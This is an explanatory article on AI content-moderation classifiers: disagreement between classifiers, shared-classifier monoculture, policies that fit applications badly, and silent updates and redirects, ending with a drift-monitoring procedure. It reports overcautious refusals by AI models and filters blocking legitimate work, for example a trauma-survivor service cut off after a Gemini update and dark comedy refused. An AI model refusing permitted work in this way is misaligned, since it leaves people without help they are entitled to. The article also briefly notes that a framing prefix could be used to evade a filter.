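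Some of Reddit's moderators are bots, so that one-in-seven figure includes more than disagreements between people. In one typical dispute, a keyword filter removed a comment for the word "europoor" and a person restored it. The paper gives two counts of disputes between people that are hard to reconcile. In one, 54% of disputed decisions involved only people. In the other, only 8% of disputes began and ended with a person. Disputes between people would then account for between 1% and 7% of all decisions.

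The true level of human disagreement could also be much higher, since a case counts as undisputed if no second moderator looks at it. The communities had all chosen to publish their moderation logs, and many were political, so they aren't typical of Reddit.

Studies in which several people judge the same text give a better comparison. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The students agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. In the study of YouTube comments, the highest kappa between people of different political leanings was 0.43, between Democrats and independents. Both studies deliberately included many texts on which the classifiers had disagreed, so these figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary text. Still, except for Llama Guard, which scores low, pairs of modern guard models seem to agree about as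 well as pairs of people on difficult material.

Some of the disagreement between people comes from missing context. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models the comments and each community's description and rules. The best model scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions but only about 0.51 on disputes between people, where guessing would score about 0.5. The text and the rules evidently didn't contain enough information to settle those disputes. A moderation API usually receives even less information, because it isn't given the community's rules.

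### What disagreement shows without a correct label

If two classifiers make opposite decisions about a message, one of them must be wrong, whatever the developer's application policy is. A developer can therefore learn something about error rates before labelling anything. If two classifiers disagree on 14% of messages, their error rates must add up to at least 14%, so at least one of them is wrong on 7% of messages or more, though the comparison doesn't show which one.

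Agreement between classifiers is limited evidence that they are right, because they can share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Moderation classifiers may well behave the same way. All five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited gave higher scores to sentences with words for LGBTQIA+ people, so a unanimous flag on such a sentence is weak evidence that it is harmful.

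Classifiers can also disagree for arbitrary reasons. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting point. The models were about equally accurate, yet roughly 30% of texts could be classified differently depending on the seed, including some on which all human annotators had agreed. The effect was stronger for texts about LGBTQ topics than for misogynistic or misandrist texts.

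Two classifiers can flag the same text differently because of their policies, thresholds, training labels or chance. The mismatch looks the same in each case, but each cause calls for a different response. A developer can change a threshold, ignore a category or choose a provider with a policy closer to their own, but cannot control the provider's random seed. The practical way to tell the causes apart is to read a few dozen of the disputed messages, which takes an afternoon.

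### If everyone uses the same classifier

In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes criticizes technology companies for deciding what people may say "without any consistent standard". Many philosophers and computer scientists think it would be worse than the current inconsistency if every application used the same classifier, though that is one way to get a consistent standard.

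The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made the best-known version of their argument in 2022, about hiring and lending. They don't object to arbitrary decisions as such. An employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason has made a mistake, but in their view hasn't necessarily wronged her, and she can apply elsewhere. The moral problem begins when every employer uses the same flawed algorithm, which they call an algorithmic leviathan. Applied to moderation, the argument runs as follows:

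1. Every classifier wrongly flags some acceptable text, and it does so consistently, because the same words and habits of writing trigger it each time.
2. Many applications use the same classifier, or classifiers trained on similar data.
3. A person whose writing triggers the classifier will therefore be blocked in most of those applications, and moving to another won't help.
4. Being shut out everywhere does a person more harm than an occasional wrong block, and nobody can justify it to her if the cause is a quirk of the classifier.
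5. A shared classifier can therefore be worse than a variety of classifiers with the same error rates.

Suppose ten applications each wrongly block 4% of acceptable messages. If they share one classifier and threshold, the same 4 messages in 100 are blocked in all ten. If they use ten classifiers whose mistakes are unrelated, about 34 messages in 100 are blocked in at least one application, and almost none in all ten. The total number of wrong blocks is the same, but the shared classifier concentrates them on fewer messages. If those messages mostly come from the same people, such as gay users writing about their lives, those people bear nearly all the harm.

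*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same individuals, but results were mixed for systems built on the same underlying model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes this danger as a bottleneck in people's opportunities and notes that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same résumé-screening service.

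The fullest reply is Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). Raghavan also co-wrote *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which showed that firms can each gain by adopting the same, more accurate algorithm and still make worse hires overall. The 2026 paper argues that a shared algorithm needn't exclude more people. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten candidates will be left without a job however many algorithms the employers use. An applicant whom one firm rejects may be the next firm's first choice, because the candidates ranked above her have already taken jobs.

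This is a good reply about hiring, but it doesn't apply to moderation, where blocking one user's post doesn't make room for another's. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a variety of algorithms would let more people in if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but they dismiss this case because it assumes extra jobs. Moderation filters do use a fixed threshold, with no limit on how many messages they can accept.

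Other replies do apply to moderation. One is that different classifiers may share so many mistakes that variety helps less than the example suggests. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had shared one model, 75% would have got none, so variety still made a large difference.

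Variety among classifiers also helps people whose messages should be blocked. If ten applications use independent classifiers that each miss 20% of violating messages, about 89% of those messages will get through in at least one application. A harasser who wants a public audience may need only one lenient forum. If all ten applications share a classifier with the same miss rate, 80% of violating messages are blocked everywhere, but anyone who finds a wording that passes can use it in all ten.

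A shared classifier also makes a bias easier to find and correct. Auditors need to test only one system, and a single update from the provider can fix the problem in every application that uses it. But the provider has to learn of the bias and decide to act, and until it does, the bias causes harm in all of those applications.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that applications sharing a classifier also make the same decisions. The homework helper and the crime-fiction tool use different thresholds, so a message that fails in one can pass in the other. Developers who rely on the provider's flags or default filter lose that variation. Even with different thresholds, a message that scores 0.99 will fail in almost every application, so a classifier that wrongly gives reclaimed slurs very high scores will harm the same users across almost all the applications that rely on it.

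How serious this is also depends on what people lose. A wrongly refused request to a writing tool matters less than a refused loan, and Creel and Hellman accept that exclusion from less important things is less concerning. But some applications are a person's main way to take part in politics or get support in a crisis. Gomez and colleagues argue that human rights law requires a justification for restricting someone's speech, and that there is no justification when a different random seed would have changed the verdict.

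Creel prefers to make firms' decisions less uniform by having each firm add some randomness. With a randomized moderation filter, a user could resend a blocked message until it passed, unless the application stored its first decision. Appeals to a person are probably a better remedy, because a human reviewer's mistakes are unlikely to be the same ones the classifier makes in other applications.

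## When the provider's policy does not fit the application

A moderation classifier usually receives only a passage of text. It has no information about who wrote the passage, who will read it or what it is for, so the same text gets roughly the same score in every application.

A provider's policy can fail to fit an application in three ways. The classifier may flag content that the application exists to handle. It may have no category for the harm that matters most in that application. And some harms depend on the reader's age or on earlier messages, which can't be determined from the text alone.

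### One sentence in four applications

Suppose someone types, "I've started cutting again and I can't let my mum find out." The sentence fits OpenAI's definition of "self-harm/intent", which covers people who say they are harming themselves. Suppose the endpoint gives it a score of 0.9 in that category. The right response still depends on the application:

| Application | Who wrote the sentence | What the application should do |
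|---|---|---|
| Crisis service | A person asking for help | Reply at once and alert a counsellor |
| Children's game | A player, in a chat that other children read | Hide it from the other players, tell the child where to get help and alert a trained adult |
| Medical record tool | A doctor quoting a patient | Copy it into the summary exactly |
| Novel-writing tool | A novelist writing dialogue | Continue the scene |

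Only the game should hide the sentence from anyone, and even there blocking is only part of the right response. Blocking it would make the crisis service turn away a person it exists to help, and the medical tool's summary might omit the most important line in the notes.

Each developer can choose a different threshold, but that doesn't solve the problem within a single application. If the novel-writing tool ignored the self-harm categories, a novelist who typed the sentence about herself would get no help. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), a study of language models as writing aids for comedians, reports the opposite mistake. One participant complained that a model wouldn't write dark material because "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide".

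Microsoft's severity grades depend partly on context. Under its definitions, the sentence could be "safe" in a medical text and low severity in a novel. As a personal statement, it could be low or medium, because Microsoft lists personal experiences of self-harm under both grades. The default filter blocks medium but not low, so a developer can't tell from the definitions whether it would block this sentence. The classifier can also apply these distinctions only if the text contains the context, and one line of dialogue doesn't show that it comes from a novel.

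A developer could add the missing context by putting "This is dialogue from a novel" in front of the text. That might lower the score, but users could type the same words to evade the filter, and the provider's policy would still apply. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave moderation systems one another's category definitions and found that classifiers with fixed labels, such as OpenAI's, didn't adopt them. Some newer classifiers do accept a written policy. With any classifier, the developer knows whether the application is a game or a crisis line and can choose how it responds to a score. On a crisis line, a high self-harm score could alert a counsellor instead of blocking the message.

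### Acceptable content that the classifier flags

Fiction often depicts things that a provider's policy counts as harmful. *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) measured how an older OpenAI classifier, text-moderation-006, treated popular television. The researchers collected 3,309 synopses of 1,392 first-season episodes from 100 shows, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to turn them into scripts, and sent those scripts to the moderation endpoint along with 81 real scripts from the same shows.

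The endpoint flagged 69% of the real scripts, 18.6% of those generated by GPT-3.5 and 17.2% of those generated by GPT-4. Violence was the most common reason, and superhero shows such as *Luke Cage* and *Daredevil* were among the worst affected. In a regression on the GPT-3.5 scripts that held age rating and other genres constant, crime-show episodes were about 17 percentage points more likely to be flagged, which is a problem for anyone building a crime-fiction tool.

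The high figure for real scripts may just reflect their length. They averaged 11,728 words, about 20 times as many as the generated ones. If each passage as long as a generated script had an independent 18.6% chance of triggering a flag, about 98% of the real scripts would have contained at least one flagged passage. The result suggests that a novelist who submits a whole chapter is more likely to trigger a flag than one who submits a paragraph, but it doesn't show that the real scripts were more violent per page.

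Many of these flags were probably correct under OpenAI's policy. A fight scene does depict violence, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would flag it. OpenAI has since replaced the classifier, so the percentages don't describe the current one, but the current definition of violence still covers fight scenes.

Ordinary business software can have the same problem. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's forum, the developer dw-eastwind (2026) described a quotation system for industrial safety equipment. When a user searched for a detection tube, which measures low concentrations of gas in workplaces, Azure's filter blocked the search because it rated the text medium severity in a category related to physical harm. The developer suspected the filter had reacted to a chemical term in the product's name. Complaints like this one don't show how often such blocks happen, since developers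 whose filters work have no reason to post.

Sometimes an application has a legitimate reason to process content that really is offensive. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to chatbots and tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how heavily the chatbots had moderated their answers. Gemini's API blocked every attempt, citing safety reasons. A company that used Gemini to review abusive posts could have the same problem.

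### Harm that has no category

Suppose a chatbot tells a retired couple to put all their savings into one company's shares. The reply could ruin them, but it contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, and nothing illegal, so none of OpenAI's thirteen categories covers it. The classifier would be correct to give it low scores under OpenAI's policy, and no threshold would separate it from good financial advice.

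In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well guardrails detect harmful content in finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts based on them, along with harmless prompts based on Wikipedia articles. One harmful prompt is a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so obscuring high haircuts would hide how risky the assets are.

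Three language models from different companies then sorted the prompts and replies into 13 categories of harm, including fraud and unqualified professional advice, or marked them as harmless. The researchers kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category. The full dataset has 58,928 prompts, many of them from existing general-purpose collections, and the specialised test set has 2,275 items.

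These are the F1 scores on the test set, as percentages:

| Classifier | Financial prompts | Medical prompts | Legal prompts | All prompts | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Azure | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
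| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

The hosted services missed almost all the harmful prompts. OpenAI's classifier had an F1 of 0.5%, which means that it caught about one harmful prompt in 400 if it made no false positives. Yet on OpenAI's own public test set, it scored 79.0% and Azure's scored 80.6%, so both work reasonably well on content that OpenAI's policy covers.

Technical jargon, which Choi and colleagues emphasise as a weakness of general-purpose guardrails, seems to explain only a small part of the hosted services' low scores. WildGuard, a general-purpose guardrail, scored 84.4% on the prompts. ExpGuard's score fell by only eight points, to 85.3%, when the researchers removed the specialised examples from its training data. The much larger gap between WildGuard and the hosted services probably comes from the hosted services' policies, since a classifier trained to detect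 hate and violence wouldn't be expected to flag a polite question about accounting. OpenAI's current "illicit" category should cover some requests for help with fraud, so a version of its classifier from before September 2024 would probably do worse on this test.

The test has weaknesses too. Much of the text is synthetic, and ExpGuard had an advantage because it was trained on data made in the same way. Only the financial labels were checked by people with professional experience, and those people were also among the paper's authors. Some of the labels are debatable. The dataset labels a question about arbitrage betting as harmful, even though by its own explanation the practice isn't always illegal. A developer of a betting tool might well accept the question.

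A category for professional advice can lead a classifier to flag ordinary counselling. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a category for specialised financial, medical and legal advice. Kim, Wang and colleagues ran the model on 258 transcripts of counselling conversations between people, and it flagged 28%, compared with 2% for OpenAI's current moderation endpoint and 1% for Google's ShieldGemma. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were in the advice category, largely because counsellors routinely make suggestions.

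The researchers also tested whether the systems could find harmful or inappropriate replies by therapists. They report recall, the share of harmful replies caught, and balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of acceptable replies passed. The false positive rates can be calculated from these two figures. The last row shows a small open model from Mistral AI that the researchers trained on examples of mental health advice.

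| System | Harmful replies caught | Acceptable replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 33% |
| Specially trained Mistral model | 51% | 35% |

Llama Guard flagged harmful and acceptable replies at almost the same rate, so its flags barely helped to tell them apart. Whether advice is harmful depends on how well it suits the client, which a general advice category can't capture. The specially trained model did better but still missed about half the harmful replies.

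These figures are rough. They are consistent with as few as 35 harmful replies, and they don't quite match the overall flag rates, probably because the paper counted the two differently. But in this study the OpenAI classifier's main fault was missing harm, and its low rates are evidence against the common assumption that a moderation classifier will block most talk of mental health.

### Harm that depends on age

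A cocktail recipe is fine in an app for adults but inappropriate in a homework helper for ten-year-olds. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has no category for alcohol and doesn't take the user's age as input. Its "sexual" category excludes sex education regardless of age, which suits an app for fifteen-year-olds better than one for six-year-olds.

The television study offers a little evidence on how well flags match age ratings. The old OpenAI classifier flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG (may be inappropriate for younger children) and 71% of those rated TV-14 (unsuitable for children under 14). A developer who used the flags to choose shows for twelve-year-olds would have rejected half of the TV-PG scripts and accepted 29% of the TV-14 ones. These percentages are imprecise because the study had only 81 real scripts across all ratings, but the flags were clearly a poor substitute for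 an age rating.

A developer who knows users' ages can at least apply different thresholds to different age groups. Azure makes this fairly easy, because an application can name a filter configuration in each request. A game could use a strict configuration for children and a looser one for adults. However, requests that include images always go through the default filter. A stricter threshold also won't help with alcohol or gambling, because none of Azure's four harm categories covers either.

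### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Suppose a user tells a chatbot over several messages that she has lost her job, that she can't go on and that she has her late father's medicines in the house. She then asks, "How many of those would be too many?" That question doesn't mention self-harm or medicine, so a classifier that received only her last message would lack the context that justifies a high score.

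In its usual chat format, Azure's filter checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, without using earlier messages as context. The language model receives the whole conversation and may recognise a danger that the filter misses. The filter also checks the model's reply, so a dangerous answer might still trigger it. But it doesn't take into account the developer's instructions to the model, which might identify the application as a crisis service or a tool for novelists.

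A developer can join the last few messages and send them to a separate moderation endpoint. This gives the classifier more context, but one alarming message can keep the combined score high long after the conversation has moved on. The added context may also not help much if the classifier isn't trained to recognise a pattern that develops over many turns. When Kim, Wang and colleagues gave moderation systems complete transcripts, OpenAI's endpoint still missed most of the harm they had identified.

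### What Azure customers can change

The mismatches are hardest to fix when the filter belongs to the hosted model, because the developer can adjust it only as far as the provider allows. On Azure, the process works as follows:

1. Any customer can change the default threshold for each category, separately for prompts and replies. The choices are to block everything graded low or above, medium or above, or only high.
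2. To turn a filter off, or to receive the grades without any blocking, the customer needs Microsoft's approval.
3. Only "managed" customers can apply for approval, and Microsoft's *Configure content filters* tells readers that it is currently impossible to become one.

Microsoft's guide to the severity levels labels the "low" threshold the "least restrictive setting", but also describes it as flagging the most content. A developer who relied on the label to loosen the filter would make it stricter.

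Changing the threshold would probably have solved the problem with the gas detection tube, since the filter had graded the search as medium. Andy Bell (2026) wrote in *Azure OpenAI API - content filtering problems* that his startup had set the filter to block only high-severity content, but it still blocked a prompt in which his team could find no such content. They removed every passage that anyone could misread, and the filter blocked the prompt again. The startup works with sensitive data, so he applied to have the filter modified. Microsoft rejected his application in spring 2026, when his company had been building its product for a year. It gave the reason as "Unmanaged" and told him that it wasn't accepting applications for managed status.

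Even the least restrictive ordinary setting is a problem for a crisis service. Microsoft's definition of high-severity self-harm includes questions about methods of suicide, so the people in the most danger may be the most likely to receive an error. *Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service* (Elhanafy, 2025) describes a medical agent that was supposed to recognise self-harm and call a special tool. Elhanafy had reduced the blocking as far as he could, but the agent sometimes failed to follow its instructions or stopped partway through.

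He accepted an anonymous contributor's suggestion to check each message with a separate classifier first. If the classifier detects self-harm, the application calls the tool directly instead of sending the message to the language model. This is sensible for a crisis service, where a counsellor should take over anyway, but it doesn't help a novelist who needs the model to write the scene.

### What Gemini customers can change

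By contrast, Gemini's adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content have been off by default since Gemini 2.5. Google says the model's own safety training is enough for most uses. Developers can turn the filters on if they want more filtering, and they don't need approval to leave them off.

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* puts self-harm, weapons, and illegal goods and services in one category, dangerous content. The developer of a thriller-writing tool might want to block instructions for self-harm and allow gunfights, but a single threshold controls both.

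Developers who want to apply their own rules can choose a setting that returns Gemini's ratings without blocking anything. On Google Cloud, only some customers can use this setting. Any customer can turn the filter off entirely, but then the application receives no ratings.

Other protections stay on regardless of the developer's settings. Google always blocks child sexual abuse material, and Gemini has built-in protections against helping with cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Another fixed filter blocks replies that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as national ID numbers and financial account numbers. This is reasonable for a public chatbot, but it could interfere with a medical record tool that has to copy a patient's ID number into a summary.

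The model itself can also refuse a request, even with every adjustable filter off. An update can disrupt a developer's arrangements too, as happened to a service for trauma survivors when Gemini changed. Even so, developers seem to face somewhat less moderation than the public does. Using GPT-4o as the judge, Lipphardt and colleagues found that the web versions of Gemini and ChatGPT each moderated 18% of answers, compared with 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. The test was small, and GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers only slightly more than expected by chance, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

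### The case for a fixed minimum

Providers have good reasons to keep some filters out of developers' control. The strongest case is child sexual abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere and which no legitimate writing tool or chatbot needs to produce. A mandatory filter for it affects honest developers only through occasional false positives.

Providers also know little about most of their customers. Anyone can open an account and claim to be writing a novel. If every developer could switch off every filter, people who wanted to misuse the model would be the first to do so. Google adds that its filters work independently of the model, so they can still block a harmful reply after someone has tricked the model into writing it. A developer who left out this protection would put other people at risk as well as the application's users.

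These arguments get weaker as the fixed minimum gets broader. Hospitals, crisis services and novelists all have good reasons to handle text that Azure grades as high-severity self-harm, and a rule strict enough for anonymous users will obstruct them. An approval process is a good compromise in principle, because the provider can find out who is asking and why before it loosens a filter. Microsoft has one but limits it to managed customers and accepts no new ones, so it refuses small developers without considering what they are building. It could let them apply and still turn down anyone who couldn't show a legitimate need.

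## Changes to the classifier after deployment

The classifier runs on the provider's servers, and the provider can change it at any time. An application can therefore start blocking different messages even if the developer never changes its code or threshold.

### How a filter changes while the code stays the same

The simplest change is retraining. The provider trains a new version of the classifier and releases it under the existing name, as AWS does with the models behind its guardrails. The application sends the same requests and gets results in the same format, but the scores are different.

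Some providers let developers control when their application switches to a new version of the classifier. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version that developers can request by name. An alias is a name, such as "latest", that the provider can point to a different version at any time. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists the snapshot omni-moderation-2024-09-26 and the alias omni-moderation-latest. OpenAI's sample code uses the alias, so a developer who copies it will get future updates automatically. OpenAI says it plans to upgrade the model continuously and warns that policies based on scores "may need recalibration over time".

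If the crime-fiction tool blocks messages that score 0.8 or more, and an updated classifier gives 0.7 to messages that used to get 0.8, the tool will start allowing those messages even though its threshold hasn't changed. An application that uses OpenAI's true-or-false flags might avoid this problem, because OpenAI can adjust its thresholds for each new model, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it would.

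A provider can also change a default. Gemini's adjustable filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5, so a developer who relied on the old default could have lost the filters by moving to a newer model, without changing any safety settings.

Even a model name with a version number may later point to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This kept applications running, whereas requests to a retired name normally return an error. But a model's refusals come from its training, so a thriller-writing tool could start refusing scenes it used to write, and its developer might not know that the model had changed.

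Repairs to a model can also change its results. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, without changing the models' names. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI advised developers whose applications use images to rerun their evaluations. Neither model is a moderation classifier, but some developers use general-purpose models to judge images, and the fix may have changed their results.

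### Perspective's scores in 2020 and 2023

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş et al., 2023) measures the effect of retraining using RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation so that researchers can give the prompt to a language model and see whether it writes something toxic. The dataset's creators scored all the text with Perspective API before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in February 2023.

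With the same text and threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. These counts give a fall of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49% in both the preprint and the published version.

The effect on an application would have depended on its threshold. These are the scores for whole sentences, which the dataset's creators had chosen so that each quarter of the scale held about 25,000:

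| Score | 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 and above | 25,000 | 5,228 |

On this text, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have blocked half as many sentences in 2023 as in 2020. A filter with a threshold of 0.75, which a developer might have chosen to avoid blocking harmless sentences, would have blocked 79% fewer.

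A lower threshold would have undone much of the change but not all of it, because some of Perspective's scores rose, moving 232 prompts from below the threshold to above it. Scores for "threat" also changed about twice as much as those for "toxicity", and scores for "flirtation" about half as much, so a developer who used several categories would have had to recalibrate each one separately.

Many of the changes look like the improvements one would hope for from retraining. Prompts containing the words "black", "white" or "sex" often went from toxic to non-toxic. Some of the largest drops in toxicity scores were for prompts with technical terms such as "Bitcoin" or with names from outside the United States, while the largest increases seemed to be for prompts with slurs. Rescoring can't show whether Perspective became more accurate overall, since that would take human labels. Either way, the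 changes would have surprised a developer who had chosen a threshold to suit the old scores.

Jigsaw ran an announcement list for Perspective but told users that it couldn't notify them of every update and that scores might change without warning. Developers also had no way to request an earlier version.

### Comparisons that mix old and new scores

Retraining also affected published rankings of language models. HELM, a public benchmark, gave 37 models the same prompts and used Perspective to measure the share of toxic replies. It added models at different times and scored each one only when it was added, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective.

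In April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all its stored replies. The toxic share changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes of rank. Ranked from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell three places because other models overtook it, though its own toxic share didn't change. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so anyone choosing among those would probably have made the same choice.

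Research on making language models less toxic had the same problem. When the researchers rescored UDDIA, a method accepted at a conference a few months earlier, its main toxicity figure, based on the worst of 25 replies to each prompt, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They could find no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published ones would have credited the new method with improvements that came from Perspective's retraining.

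A developer who changes language models can easily mistake a change in the classifier for a change in the quality of the replies. Suppose the classifier flagged 3% of a chatbot's replies last year and flags 2% now, after a switch to a new model. The new model may produce fewer harmful replies, or the classifier may have become less strict. A developer who kept a sample of last year's replies can find out by scoring them again with the current classifier.

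### A Gemini preview that became another model

In spring 2025, developers could request a test version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro under the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, where the last four digits are a date. On May 6, Google released a newer version, 05-06, and redirected the old name to it. Google announced the redirect only on the day it took effect, near the end of a post mostly about coding. In that post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) told developers that "no action is required". Many developers later complained of a silent redirect.

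Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, built a service that helped survivors of sexual violence turn their accounts into structured reports for legal use. According to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, he told The Register, a technology news site, that Gemini had stopped processing such accounts after the update. He said therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used his apps, and that some clients had been cut off partway through their stories. He also said another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder had become unusable. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but gave no explanation at the time.

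A post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, describes what appears to be the same service. Another developer replied that the redirect caused the problem. The timing makes this plausible, but the post mentions only the new version, not the name the application had been requesting. If the developer had switched to 05-06 deliberately, the redirect wasn't the cause.

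Another reply pointed out that 05-06 was a test version, not meant for production. Google had warned in documentation from March 2025 that it could swap one experimental model for another without notice. Google was therefore arguably within its rules, and a service for people in distress shouldn't have depended on a test version. But developers had reason to treat the model as fixed, because a date in a model's name strongly suggests that it won't change.

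### Refusals and filter settings

The developer who wrote the forum post had turned off every Gemini safety filter and was getting replies such as "I can't help with that" or vague boilerplate. The model wrote those replies, so the filters could have been off, as the developer had asked, while the model itself refused. Techzine reported instead that the update seemed to have made the safety settings unusable.

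A filter block usually looks different. In *New Censorship in Google AI Studio*, a user of Google's testing website describes complete answers that appeared and were replaced a second later by a "content blocked" message. Nobody from Google confirmed the cause, but this is what one would expect from a filter that checks finished text.

Filter blocks and model refusals have different solutions, so an application should record them separately. A developer can often loosen a filter by changing its threshold. If the model refuses, the developer has to reword the instructions, go back to an older version or find another model. Filter blocks are easy to count where the API reports them, but a refusal arrives as an ordinary reply, so the developer needs a way to recognise it from its wording.

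### Google's response and later redirects

Developers soon found ways to check which model they were getting. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long forum thread about the redirect, one developer reports spending hours looking for a bug before noticing that each response listed the model as 05-06, although the application had requested 03-25.

Others, who didn't trust the names, sent identical requests to several versions, using the settings that make output most repeatable, and compared the text, token counts and word probabilities. They reported in the same thread that the 03-25 name still led to the original model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, but not on the Gemini API, so two Google customers could get different models under the same name on the same day.

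Google staff replied to the thread eight days after it began and said they would take the feedback into account. In another thread, *Massive Regression*, a Gemini product manager promised early notice of future switches and clear guidelines on the stability of model names. Google later promised in its documentation to give at least two weeks' notice before deprecating a preview model, according to a passage quoted in *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND*.

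The redirects continued. On February 26, 2026, Google gave 11 days' notice that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9. On that date, it pointed the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The October switch from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 involved a fully released model, so the redirects can no longer be defended as limited to previews. Google's release notes first mention that switch on the day it happened.

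### A classifier that doesn't change

OpenAI planned to upgrade its moderation classifier continuously, but the "latest" model is more than two years old. OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet still describes the snapshot of September 26, 2024, and no newer general moderation model appears in its list of snapshots or in its changelog up to November 24, 2026. The changelog does record the release that month of the separate classifier for child sexual abuse images.

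OpenAI's chat models have changed a great deal over the same period. OpenAI updated the chat-latest alias four times between late June and late November 2026. The sample code in its moderation guide now pairs GPT-6.2 Astra with a classifier built on GPT-4o. The classifier's published test results date from 2024, so they give little idea of how well it classifies a current model's replies.

A classifier that never changes has an advantage for developers, because a threshold chosen in 2024 still applies to the same scores, but it can miss more violations as language changes. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the violations on a forum, and users then invent a coded insult that it never catches. Once the insult makes up 15% of violations, the classifier will catch only 68% of all violations (80% of the remaining 85%).

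Pozzobon and colleagues point out that people's views of what is toxic also change over time and differ between places. Words that a forum's members accepted in 2024 may offend them in 2026, but an old classifier will still apply the judgements of the people who labelled its training data.

### Pinning a version

A developer who pins a snapshot avoids unexpected changes when the alias moves to a new version, but also misses improvements, such as a correction for bias against gay users. A sensible arrangement is to use the snapshot for real decisions and also send a sample of traffic to the alias. When their results start to differ, the developer can study the new version before adopting it. Pinning OpenAI's classifier currently misses no improvements, because there is no newer version. Every snapshot will eventually be retired, though, so a developer who pins one will still have to switch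 versions later.

Many services offer no snapshot, and the Gemini case is a reason not to rely on a snapshot's name alone. Developers therefore need their own way to detect changes.

### A daily check

The basic method is to send the classifier the same messages every day and compare the results. It takes five steps:

1. Collect about 1,000 messages and label them according to the application policy. Include ordinary traffic, clear violations, acceptable messages that mention different groups, and plenty of messages that score close to the threshold, since those are the likeliest to change sides. Remove personal details, then leave the set unchanged.
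2. Score the whole set several times on the first day. Some services may return slightly different scores for the same text, and this shows how large the normal variation is.
3. Score the set again every day, with the same code and settings as the live application.
4. Save every score and flag, along with the date, the model name requested and the model name returned.
5. Compare each day's results with those from the first day, and send an alert if the returned name changes, if the scores move by more than the normal variation, or if decisions change.

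An update often changes the scores before it changes any decisions. If the scores for 1,000 messages have stayed the same for months and then all move slightly on the same day, the provider has almost certainly changed something, even if no message has crossed the threshold.

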